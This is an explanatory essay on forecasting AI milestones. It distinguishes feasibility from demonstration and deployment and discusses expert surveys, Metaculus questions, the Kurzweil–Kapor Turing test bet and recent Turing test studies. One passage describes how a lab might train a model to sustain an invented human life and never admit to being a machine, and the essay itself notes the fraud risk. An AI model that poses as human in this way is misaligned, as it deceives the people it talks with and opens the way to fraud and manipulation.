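# Forecasting AI milestones that are feasible but that nobody has reason to demonstrate

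## The different dates an AI milestone can have

An AI milestone forecast is an estimate of when an AI system will first reach a stated achievement, such as beating the best human players at a named game. Researchers collect these forecasts partly for their own sake and partly because the nearer ones can be checked within a few years, which gives some idea of how far to trust the same people's guesses about human-level AI.

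In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down block towers with a catapult. The median answer was a 90% chance within six years. Of the 32 tasks in the survey, only poker had an earlier 90% date. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June 2023 essay on AI forecasting, Alexander found that AI systems were by then writing high-school essays, but that none could yet beat the best Angry Birds players.

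The game may have been harder than the researchers thought, or a strong lab may have been able to win at it within months but none cared to. AI Impacts had asked when a lab could win, and the fact that no lab did so in seven years does not settle that question.

### Four dates

A milestone becomes *feasible* when one of the best-resourced labs could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. It is *privately achieved* when a system reaches it but nobody outside the lab can check. It is *demonstrated* when a system reaches it publicly, under conditions that others can check. It is *deployed* when the capability is in regular use, which also requires acceptable cost, reliability and permission.

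Suppose the milestone is a robot that tunes an upright piano as well as the best human tuners. In year 0, a well-funded robotics lab could build one in eight months, but it works on warehouse automation instead because the piano market is small. In year 3, two of its engineers teach a spare robot arm to tune the piano in the canteen. The arm does this very well, but the company keeps the result secret because the arm belongs to an unannounced product. In year 5, a conservatory holds a blind listening test in front of an audience, and the robot wins. Tuning firms start sending robots to customers in year 9, once a robot's visit costs less than a human tuner's and insurers will cover its work on concert grands.

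The time from feasibility to demonstration, five years here, is the *demonstration lag*. Anyone who wrote in year 4 that AI could not tune a piano was wrong and had no way to find out. Some of these dates can also coincide or change order. A lab that works in the open achieves and demonstrates a milestone on the same day, and a company may quietly use a capability internally before any outsider has checked it. The only fixed rule is that a milestone cannot be achieved before it is feasible.

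The lag between when an AI milestone becomes feasible and when someone demonstrates it varies widely. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, a programming contest in Japan, and beat every human finalist in an exhibition match. The lag was probably short in this case, because OpenAI sponsored the event and had a strong reason to enter its system as soon as it was ready.

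The board game Stratego, in which each player hides the identity of the pieces, is a harder case to interpret. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos, a system from researchers at four American universities, beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one with four draws. The team worked on a small budget, which suggests that a company with far more computing power could have done this sooner. But the system's main advantage was the idea of using a second neural network to estimate what the hidden pieces are, and more money would not reliably have produced that idea sooner. It is therefore unclear whether the milestone became feasible years before the demonstration or only months.

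The abstract reasoning puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 are the clearest example of the gap between demonstration and deployment. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on them at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. With those results AI passed the nominal human baseline for the first time, but nobody runs a service at $20,000 per task.

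### What "feasible" means

The questionnaire told respondents to treat a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs "could implement it in less than ...". *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) kept this wording, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) used it again for a 2023 survey. The definition has three parts, and each affects the date.

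The lab in the definition is one of the best resourced, so it matters little whether a university group would struggle with the task or a typical company could afford it. The definition also does not specify how much of the lab's money and staff the project may use. Taken literally, a task is feasible even if it would occupy half of the lab for eleven months, though no manager would approve that for Angry Birds. Running costs are also irrelevant unless the task description includes them. AI Impacts' separate question about "high-level machine intelligence" did include them, by asking for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Even there, AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", which excludes deployment.

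A milestone is feasible if a lab could complete the work in less than a year. This includes things that do not exist yet, but excludes milestones that still need a long research programme. Even a lab that started on the first feasible day might need most of a year to finish, so a 2016 forecast that a milestone would be feasible within six years should be checked against what the public could have seen by 2023, not 2022. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, allowed for that extra year when checking the forecasts.

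The question also includes the phrase "if they chose to", and AI Impacts added an explicit instruction to ignore whether any lab would choose to. Motives such as money, fame and curiosity therefore don't affect the answer. The question is counterfactual: what would happen if a strong lab tried? Only a trial can answer that directly. Levermore noted that a thing can be feasible without having happened, although anything that has happened must have been feasible.

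There are good reasons to ask AI researchers when a milestone will be feasible rather than when it will be demonstrated. They know more about what their methods can do than about what a company's board will fund. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape AI's path, and the decision to attempt an unprofitable milestone is one of those factors. But readers misinterpret the answers if they treat them as forecasts of when milestones will be demonstrated.

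### Who makes the forecasts, and how questions resolve

Expert surveys are the main source of feasibility forecasts. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Each respondent considered four tasks, so each task drew around 250 estimates. For each task, the respondent gave three pairs of a probability and a date. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves.

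The 2016 numbers come from fewer people. Each milestone went to a random subset of at least 24 respondents, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts also split respondents between two forms of the question. Some gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the milestone; for Angry Birds their medians were two, four and six years. The others gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years, and their median for 10 years was 90%. So the first group's median answer put a 90% chance at 2022, while the second group's gave 90% for 2026, for the same task under the same definition. The six-year figure may reflect only a dozen or two answers.

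Experts can also miss what has already happened. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat top human players at poker, and the three judges who graded the milestones for Alexander agreed that this met the survey's poker milestone. Yet the 2022 respondents gave even odds that the milestone would be met by 2027. Alexander considered whether they had mistrusted a question about something already done, and compared their poker forecast with their forecasts for five milestones that, in the judges' view, ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. The respondents had predicted that those would take four to ten years, so suspicion of a trick question does not explain much of their error on poker.

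In a forecasting tournament, participants answer many questions and are scored once the outcomes are known. The website Metaculus runs one more or less permanently. It awards points and gives more weight to forecasters with better records when it combines their answers. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions there in which the combined forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points on average, and by 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, using 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Subject experts and "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records, did about equally well overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* similarly evaluates a survey about a single year.

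In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if an event happens by a stated date. A price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30%, though fees and the wait for payment distort the price somewhat.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is something between a survey and a tournament. Its organisers had surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in eight waves by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty, so an average of such forecasts can look much more certain than the forecasts themselves.

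Forecasts can't be scored, or bets paid out, until a question *resolves*, which happens when somebody applies its written rules, the *resolution criteria*, and declares the answer. "Will an AI system beat the top-ranked human on twenty unseen Angry Birds levels, in public, before 2029?" can resolve, but "Will it be feasible before 2029?" cannot, at least while nobody tries, because no event marks the day it becomes feasible. Markets and tournaments therefore tend to ask about demonstrations, while AI Impacts' surveys ask about feasibility. A tournament forecast of 2031 and a survey forecast of 2027 for what sounds like the same milestone may be compatible, because the first is for a demonstration and the second is for feasibility.

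Some questions are resolved by opinion, such as the panel's question about whether AI progress by 2030 will be slow, moderate or rapid, which depends on what the panellists will later say. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, objected that it misreported the answers by summarising them as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. The organisers of an Angry Birds contest for AI programs cited the 2016 survey on their website as pressure to do better, according to *Atari early*, a post on the survey's first milestones to come due.

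### Two opposite errors

A missing demonstration does not prove that AI is unable to reach a milestone. One of the milestones in the 2016 forecasts was writing a high-school history essay that would earn high grades. In February 2023, Levermore marked it as not yet met, partly on the reasoning that somebody would already have handed in an essay written entirely by ChatGPT and talked about it publicly if it had done well. There was also some direct evidence. One teacher had rated two ChatGPT essays below average, and a history teacher whom a commenter consulted gave another a 5 out of 9, which is a strong pass but not a high mark.

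That judgement may well have been right about ChatGPT, but it looks wrong about feasibility. Levermore later thought that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, met the standard, and that its abilities seemed fully developed by February. If so, a well-resourced lab already had the capability before anyone had demonstrated it publicly, even though students, teachers and journalists were all watching for this milestone. The lack of a public demonstration should count much less against the feasibility of a milestone that few people are watching for, such as the catapult game.

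The opposite error is to excuse every missed forecast by saying that nobody tried. The clause "if they chose to" makes this easy. A researcher who gives a 90% chance of feasibility within six years is right if somebody succeeds, and can always say that the labs had other priorities if nobody does. Used this way, the forecast has very little value because no outcome can count against it.

The excuse that nobody tried is more plausible for some milestones than for others. The median respondent in the same survey gave a 50% chance that within five and a half years a machine could fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee. Alexander's 2023 list also marks this milestone as unmet, but the excuse is much harder to believe here because such a machine has obvious buyers. Testing the excuse requires a *serious attempt*, meaning an effort with a stated budget, team and time, large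 enough that its failure would be evidence about feasibility. A failed serious attempt counts against the forecast. If nobody has made one, the forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted, and a forecaster who was confident in 2016 has earned no credit for it.

To avoid both errors, the forecaster first decides which event the question is about and estimates when it will become feasible. The forecaster then estimates who would pay to demonstrate it and when, using the history of prizes and of late milestones as a guide. Combining these estimates gives a date, which the forecaster may revise later depending on whether an announcement follows.

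## Deciding which event the question asks about

The right date to forecast depends on who will use the forecast.

Someone who plans against misuse needs the feasible date. A criminal group with a program that can pass for a victim's nephew through an hour of text messages will not demonstrate it publicly, so a planner who waits for a demonstration may first hear about it from the victims. The feasible date is cautious because it marks what the best-resourced labs could do, and most criminals have far fewer resources. But some governments have nearly as many, and the planner can add a few years for everyone else.

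An investor needs the deployment date, because a piano-tuning robot earns very little before then.

A tournament entrant has to forecast the date set by the resolution criteria, even if that date seems odd. If a question resolves when a particular contest awards a particular medal, the entrant has to forecast whether the contest will survive, and knowing about AI may help less than knowing about the contest.

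Forecasts mislead when someone asks for one of these dates and checks the answer against another. This is hard to avoid when the question is about feasibility, and Levermore faced this problem when scoring the 2016 expert survey in 2023.

### Grading feasibility forecasts by public results

Levermore counted a task in the survey as met only if an AI system had publicly done it by February 2023. By that rule, ten of the 32 tasks were met, though Levermore thought the true count could be between seven and 15. The respondents' median answers implied about nine.

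Levermore also gave the forecasts a *Brier score*, a standard measure of accuracy for probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the probability given for each task and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Levermore rounded each median forecast down to the nearest of the survey's three levels, so a task with a 10% date three years out and a 50% date ten years out counted as a 10% forecast. The few tasks whose 10% date still lay ahead also counted as 10% forecasts.

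The respondents scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if all their dates had been one and a half times as far away, and 0.29 if all had been sooner by the same factor. Levermore concluded that they had done fairly well. But someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that turned out to be met, would also have scored about 0.21, though they would have needed hindsight to choose that number.

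Commenters objected that the method unfairly marks the experts down for milestones that no lab chose to attempt, even though the survey had told the experts to ignore whether labs would try. One commenter thought the Angry Birds milestone looked quite achievable and that probably nobody had attempted it. Levermore agreed that this was a weakness of the analysis, and also of the survey, whose questions nobody could cleanly resolve.

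Levermore was asked how many more tasks AI would have achieved if top labs had tried a year earlier, and named four candidates: Angry Birds, folding laundry, playing Atari games well after 20 minutes of practice, and learning Go from no more games than a human plays. After less than 15 minutes' thought, and without much confidence, Levermore put a 40–50% chance on two of the four. If that means at least two, and the tasks are independent and equally likely, each has roughly a 35% chance.

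The objection is right in principle but makes almost no difference to the 0.21. Angry Birds, laundry and the Atari task all counted as 50% forecasts after rounding, and a 50% forecast adds 0.25 to the total whether or not the task is met. The Go task counted as 10%, so a success there would have worsened the experts' score. The objection matters only if the forecasts are rounded less. For Angry Birds, a straight line between the median 50% and 90% dates gives 80% at the five and a half years that Levermore used. An 80% forecast adds 0.64 if the task is unmet and 0.04 if it is met, so rounding down to 50% protected the experts from a worse score on the task that commenters complained about.

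About 70% of the 0.21 comes from six tasks that were counted as 10% forecasts but had already happened, including writing Python code and answering open-ended questions. The experts' largest mistake was expecting language tasks too late, which has nothing to do with labs failing to try.

A single verdict can also change the score. Counting the high-school essay as met, as Levermore considered doing, would move the score from 0.21 to 0.24. Some verdicts depended on the exact wording of the question. One commenter had planned to mark speech transcription as unmet because AI could not match the best human transcribers, but the survey had asked only about a typical human. Another thought StarCraft could be marked met or unmet, depending on whether the question implied a limit on how fast the program may click.

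Levermore suggested that future surveys ask what has happened instead of what is feasible, since the answers would be easier to check. That is true, but the answers would also depend on whether anyone bothered to make the thing happen.

### One system, four tests and no organiser

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* is among the site's most popular AI questions. To resolve it, a single AI system must do four things:

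- It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
- It must answer Winograd schemas, which are sentences containing a pronoun that only common sense can settle. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the system has to work out that "it" means the trophy.
- It must learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.
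- It must pass a Turing test, in which judges hold written conversations and try to tell the machine from a person. The test has to be of the type that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.

A single system that could do all of this would have little commercial value. Leading models have been able to do school mathematics for some time. Specialised programs have beaten the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, but they can't sit an exam, and the labs whose models can sit exams have no customers asking for one that also plays the game. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market on the site Manifold, one trader bet against the milestone, citing the game and the requirement for a unified system.

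*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, with judges who try to make the system fail rather than a fixed set of exam questions. Metaculus's administrators interpreted the clause using transcripts of old contests, in which judges had given the chatbots Winograd schemas, so a few minutes of friendly chat would probably not satisfy it.

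The Loebner Prize has not run since 2019. A separate question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), required the contest itself to award the medal. Its five forecasters had a median of July 2031, but Metaculus closed the question in March 2025 and resolved it as "Ambiguous". The weakly-general question avoids this problem because it requires only a test *of the type* that would win the medal. Somebody still has to organise such a test, find informed judges and enter a system that can also play the game.

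The Metaculus forecast has changed a lot. The median was 18 October 2025 when the Manifold market opened. In December 2024 it was 11 December 2026, and by June 2026 Metaculus showed 23 June 2028. The latest reading, from the second half of 2026, combines forecasts from about 1,800 people and has a median of 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The question was still open at that point.

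The expected date slipped by a year and a half between December 2024 and June 2026, even though models improved quickly in that time at almost everything the criteria mention. Forecasters may have come to think that the adversarial test was harder than it looked, or they may have noticed that nobody was going to run it. A single median date can't separate these explanations, and a reader who cites the question as a forecast of AI ability is assuming that only the technology affects the date.

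### A bet on a two-hour conversation

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit, administers the bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

The rules are unusually thorough. As Kurzweil set them out in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), a committee of three appoints three judges and three human "foils". Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text message for two hours apiece, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A session contains at least three trials. Foils and computer may both lie about their lives. The computer has to satisfy two conditions:

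1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The second condition is stricter than it looks, because even a perfect imitator would fail a single trial almost half the time. If the judges cannot tell the computer from the humans, they can only rank the four candidates at random. The computer then has a nine in 16 chance (56%) of ranking in the top half, with ties counting in its favour. The other condition does not lower this chance if each judge labels only the bottom-ranked candidate a machine, since any computer that meets the ranking condition then meets both.

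The published rules don't specify how many trials the computer must win. If one win in three is enough, the flawless imitator passes a session 92% of the time. If it needs two, the figure is 59%, and if it needs all three, 18%. The committee is responsible for settling such details, so predicting how it will do so is a large part of the question.

Kurzweil, another committee member or the Foundation may call a session before 2029, though nobody appears to have done so yet. A committee member who calls one must provide or raise the money, and the Foundation need not run more than two early sessions. The rules also provide for a final session in 2029, so this bet, unlike the weakly-general question, has an organiser who has promised to hold the test, though no lab has promised to prepare for it.

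#### What short tests have found

AI systems already pass easier versions of the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The 284 participants were psychology students at UC San Diego and online workers. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which suggests that they were not just guessing.

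GPT-4.5 did this well only when its instructions told it to play a character, a rather introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. When the instructions told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human, its rate fell to 36%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that the models can appear human but are not so good at working out how to. Bringing out the ability took about a page of instructions. A forecaster who had seen only the 36% result would have underestimated what was feasible.

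Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which interrogators took for the human 59% of the time. The drop from GPT-4.5's 73% could reflect the change of model, the longer games, or both. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 gives a cleaner comparison, because it played both lengths against online workers. Its rate fell from 65% to 56%, but with about 150 games at each length, that drop could easily be chance. So tripling the time did not make the models easy to identify, though it may have hurt them slightly. A two-hour interview would be eight times longer still, and Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, expert interrogators and cash incentives to future work.

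The interrogators in these games were also fairly gentle. In 61% of games they made small talk. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or used known tricks for derailing chatbots, but few people tried this. One commenter on *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a forum post about the study, described playing the online version and opening by asking how many words the question contained. The machine answered eight and kept that answer when challenged. The human correctly answered nine and seemed irritated to be asked again. Judges picked by a committee for a $20,000 bet would arrive with a list of such questions. Newer models count words better, so the list would have to change.

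An earlier experiment, reported in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025), had the opposite result. It followed Turing's original instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for the human. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, and Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the positive results in other studies. The 15-minute games weaken that explanation, though not for every model. The two studies are compatible if newer models imitate people better than GPT-4 did, or if the character instructions matter as much as Jones and Bergen found.

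#### Who would train for it

A lab that wanted to win the bet would probably train a model to keep up one invented life for two hours, make ordinary mistakes, act a little tired, show annoyance at silly questions and never admit to being a machine. Jones and Bergen note that a language model could learn its character through extra training instead of written instructions. But companies sell assistants, which say that they are AIs unless instructed otherwise. The prize goes to charity, and few customers other than some makers of companion apps would pay for a model that denies being an AI. Jones and Bergen also warn that systems that can pass for people could be used for fraud and manipulation, so a lab that announced such a model could expect more criticism than praise.

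Kurzweil could still win. He, the committee or the Foundation could enter an ordinary public model with well-written instructions in 2029, and it might be good enough by then without any special training. Kapor could also concede. But predicting either outcome is different from predicting when a two-hour imitation becomes feasible, and it may already be feasible.

In October 2025, the 525 forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning the bet. A month later, the Manifold page *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two markets on the same bet at 52% and 55%. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which pays out only when the Foundation announces a winner, had stood at 60% in July. Play money, different crowds and worries about paperwork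 may all contribute to the gap, so the 30-point difference isn't a measure of disagreement about AI alone.

A better comparison is with another Metaculus forecast from the same month as the 85%, which gave a median date of 10 May 2029 for the first AI to pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test (Metaculus, 2022). That implies a chance of only a little over half by the end of 2029. The two tests sound about equally hard. Different people answered the two questions, and the detailed criteria may differ, but one plausible reason for the higher figure is that somebody has already committed to holding the session in 2029.

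### How much the wording alone can move

Even when a question is explicitly about feasibility, people can answer a different one. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others, chosen at random, estimated the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

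The 69-year gap makes little sense on its face. An occupation is a set of tasks, or one complicated task, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, which rules out one group being more pessimistic as the explanation. The gap also appeared in earlier surveys, with dates of 2061 for tasks and 2136 for occupations in 2016, and 2060 and 2164 in 2022.

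Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about all occupations had first considered particular ones, such as surgeon, which may have brought the difficulties to mind. Some respondents may have taken "tasks" to mean desk work and "occupations" to include manual work.

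Respondents may also have factored in adoption. Both questions included an instruction to ignore it, but "full automation of labor", the survey's name for the later event, sounds like a world in which nobody has a job. Respondents could easily have confused whether a machine could do a surgeon's work with whether hospitals would let it. Adoption can hardly explain the whole gap, because employers would have to keep hiring people for nearly 70 years after machines had become both better and cheaper at everything. More likely, several of these causes contribute. The 2116 figure also depends on extrapolating fitted curves well past the years that many respondents considered, so it is safer to read it as "not for a very long time" than as a date.

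In all three surveys, forecasts for all-task automation were also about 20 years later when respondents gave a probability for a fixed year instead of a year for a fixed probability.

Reminding forecasters to ignore adoption is evidently not enough. It helps if question writers instead give thresholds that a reader can apply. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did this for its scenarios of AI progress by 2030, which count a capability if some system can do the task about as reliably as a 2025 professional, with computing costs no higher than what the professional would earn in the same time. Forecasters can still misread that definition, but it leaves no room for adoption hurdles such as hospital licensing.

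### Five ways to write the question

Take the piano-tuning robot again, and suppose that no company has any plan to build one. The question could take any of these forms:

| Resolved by | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Public achievement | Will a robot beat a panel of professional tuners in a public blind test before 2030? |
| A panel's view of feasibility | On 1 January 2030, will at least two of these three named engineers say that a top lab could build such a robot in less than a year? |
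| Other forecasters' answers | What median probability of feasibility will this group of 50 forecasters give in December 2029? |
| A test that the writer will run | The writer will hold a blind test on 1 December 2029, open to any robot. Will a robot win? |
| A stated prize or budget | If somebody offers $5 million for such a robot before 2028, will a robot win the money before 2030? (Void if nobody offers it.) |

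#### Public achievement

This is the usual form because anyone can check the answer, it leaves little room for favouritism, and forecasters get their scores on time. It suits milestones that many people want to reach. For the piano robot, it mostly measures whether anybody cares, so a "no" in 2030 would reveal very little about robotics.

A writer who uses it anyway can avoid some of these problems. The criteria should not depend on a single contest that might close, as the Loebner question's did. They should not require a combination of skills that nobody wants in one system, unless the question is about that combination. They should also settle the small ambiguities that Levermore's commenters argued about, such as whether the standard is a typical human or the best one.

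#### A panel's view of feasibility

A panel addresses what the forecaster wanted to know, but its answer is an opinion. One would-be bettor declined to bet on a Manifold market about "weak AGI" that was to resolve by agreement among industry experts. The bettor considered such experts biased and asked for a test that a system either passes or fails.

*Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* shows a better way to write this kind of question. It resolves normally if an AI system beats the community's forecasts before 2026. If that doesn't happen, and no negative result appears late in 2025, it resolves to the writer's own probability that an existing AI could have done it with "4 months of individual-engineering time". The writer promised not to trade in the market. The budget is the best part because it gives people a specific claim to argue about. If the question were only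 whether a lab could do it, each reader could imagine a different lab.

The incentive is still slightly off, because a trader who privately knows that the task is feasible makes no money if the judge will never find out. The price therefore drifts towards a guess at the judge's probability. Naming several judges in advance and averaging their probabilities reduces the influence of any one judge's quirks, but it doesn't help if they all lack the same information. Manifold's *AGI When?* has a related problem. It resolves to the year in which a system is first *capable* of passing a hard Turing test, but for testing criteria it refers traders to the Kurzweil–Kapor rules and a similar Metaculus question, which describe tests that somebody has to hold.

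#### Forecasting other forecasters

Forecasters can also be scored on how well they predict one another's forecasts, which doesn't require waiting for the event or even being able to observe it. This is one of the few ways to give people a reason to think hard about a milestone that may never be tested. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include such "intersubjective" measures in their survey of ways to identify good forecasters when questions may take many years to resolve.

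Scoring forecasts against the group's later opinion rewards forecasters for predicting what the group will believe. If 50 forecasters share a mistake about feasibility, one who recognizes the mistake loses points, at least until the others recognize it too. The method works better when the group will learn more before the question is scored, and the group forecasting the piano robot may learn nothing new by 2029 if no one builds it.

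People also find these questions confusing. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" to describe AI progress. Suppose a respondent sees a 51% chance of unmistakably rapid progress and a 49% chance of almost none. The share voting "rapid" will then be close to either 100% or zero. The most likely result is near 100%, but the average is about 51%, and it is unclear which one to enter. A respondent who expects 30% to vote "slow" also gives the same answer whether they are nearly certain of that number or only slightly favour it. After critics pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded its report to present the figures as predicted votes instead of probabilities.

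#### A test that the writer will run

If the question's writer promises to hold the test, the forecast no longer depends on whether someone else organises it. Holding the test can be surprisingly cheap. A Kurzweil–Kapor session with three trials takes 72 hours of interviews, and human foils are present for 54 of them. Paying judges and foils $100 an hour each would cost $12,600, less than the stake on the bet. The piano test needs a hall, some tuners and an audience for an afternoon.

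The promise has to be believable, so a third party should hold the money and the rules should be complete on the day the question opens, including how many trials count as a win. A more basic limit is that holding a test doesn't produce a system to enter in it. This matters less for chatbots, because an organiser can enter whichever public model does best with good instructions, and a poor result is some evidence about current products. An organiser can't obtain a piano-tuning robot as easily. If no robot enters, or a research group enters an adapted warehouse arm that breaks a string, the question resolves "no" and the feasible date is as uncertain as before. Reducing that uncertainty takes a serious attempt, with funding for the engineering as well as the venue.

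#### A forecast that depends on a prize or budget

The remaining form makes that spending a condition of the question. It is closest to the survey definition of feasibility, because "if somebody spends $5 million on it" is a concrete version of "if they chose to". A writer can also ask the same question at $100,000, $5 million and $100 million. If the probabilities barely rise with the budget, forecasters think the obstacle is technical.

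The main drawback of making the question conditional on a prize is that usually nobody offers the prize, so the question becomes void and forecasters get no score for their effort. Those who expect this won't bother to think carefully.

Sponsors tend to offer prizes for things that look nearly possible, so news of a $5 million prize is itself a sign that the robot is close. A forecaster may rightly give a high probability *given that* the prize exists, even if the money would do nothing to speed up the work. Treating that conditional forecast as a measure of the prize's effect would therefore exaggerate what the money can do.

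A sponsor can deal with both problems by lottery. Suppose a foundation lists 20 neglected milestones, promises to fund a prize for one of them, and picks that one at random after the forecasts are in. Each milestone then has a known 5% chance of being chosen, and forecasters can't infer from the choice which one is nearest. They have some reason to forecast all 20 carefully and honestly, though the foundation funds only one prize. A 5% chance of being scored may not be enough to motivate them, but larger rewards for forecasts on the chosen milestone would probably help.

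Even without a lottery, a question writer can ask for both the plain forecast and the conditional one. If forecasters give the robot a 4% chance of a public win before 2030, but 60% if somebody offers $5 million by 2028, they mainly doubt that anyone will pay for it. If the conditional forecast is only 7%, they mainly doubt that anyone could build the robot in time.

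## Estimating feasibility when nobody has seriously tried

Whether a strong lab could win at Angry Birds depends on how hard we assume it tries. We can therefore write feasibility as F(t, B), the probability that a serious attempt would succeed if it began at time t with budget B. The budget is the most the team can spend on salaries, computing and equipment. A larger budget can't lower F, because the team doesn't have to spend it all.

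The values below are invented, for attempts that start today.

| Attempt | Budget | F for Angry Birds | F for a puzzle that needs a new idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students, one summer | $5,000 | 10% | 2% |
| A university group, one year | $500,000 | 40% | 5% |
| A leading lab, just under a year | $50 million | 85% | 8% |

On these numbers, Angry Birds is out of reach for the students but feasible for the lab. AI Impacts' survey definition covers only the lab. Money makes little difference to the puzzle, and Stratego may have been a milestone of that kind.

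F also rises over time, even when nobody works on the milestone. Labs build better general models for other reasons, and the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling, so the students' $5,000 buys more each year. Each budget therefore has its own feasible date, when F first passes a chosen level such as 50%. A neglected milestone might become feasible for a leading lab in 2027 and for two students in 2032.

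When nobody has seriously attempted a task, a forecaster can still estimate its feasibility by drawing on results from similar tasks, adjusting a performance trend, running a cheap pilot or asking experts.

### Inferring from tasks that need the same skills

The forecaster first splits the milestone into skills. An Angry Birds program has to read the screen, predict how a tower of blocks will fall, and plan several shots on a level it has never seen. For each skill, the forecaster looks for a system that has already shown it at the required level, and estimates the chance that the skill would carry over to the milestone. If each of the three has a 90% chance, and so does getting them to work together, multiplying the four chances gives about 66%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because multiplying treats the four as independent, and a lab that can solve one of these problems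 is more likely to solve the others.

The list of required skills is often more useful than the product of their probabilities. A piano-tuning robot has to hear small differences in pitch, which phone apps already measure, and turn a very tight pin by a tiny amount so that the pin stays in place. Few tasks that robots have done in public need the second skill, so the forecaster should spend most of the available time on it.

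This method usually fails because tasks that look alike to people need different skills. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage evaluates predictions he had made a year earlier, including a 70% chance that an AI system would play Montezuma's Revenge at a superhuman level by the end of 2017. By then the best learning method had reached a median score of 434% across about 50 Atari games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional tester 100%, but it was still not superhuman at Montezuma's Revenge. Most Atari games award points often, so a learning program gets frequent feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all, and high scores in the other games were poor evidence that a program could do this.

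The comparison tasks are also a biased sample, since researchers tend to finish the easier ones first. A forecaster who lists only successes will overestimate F, so the list should include any similar task that researchers seriously tried and failed to do.

### Adjusting a trend for effort and hardware

If programs have been improving for years at a neglected task, the forecaster can extend the trend, but because small teams produced it, the result only shows when small teams would succeed. To estimate when a leading lab could succeed, the forecaster also has to record the staff, hardware and data behind each result, estimate how much each doubling of resources improves performance, and add the improvement that a leading lab's resources would bring.

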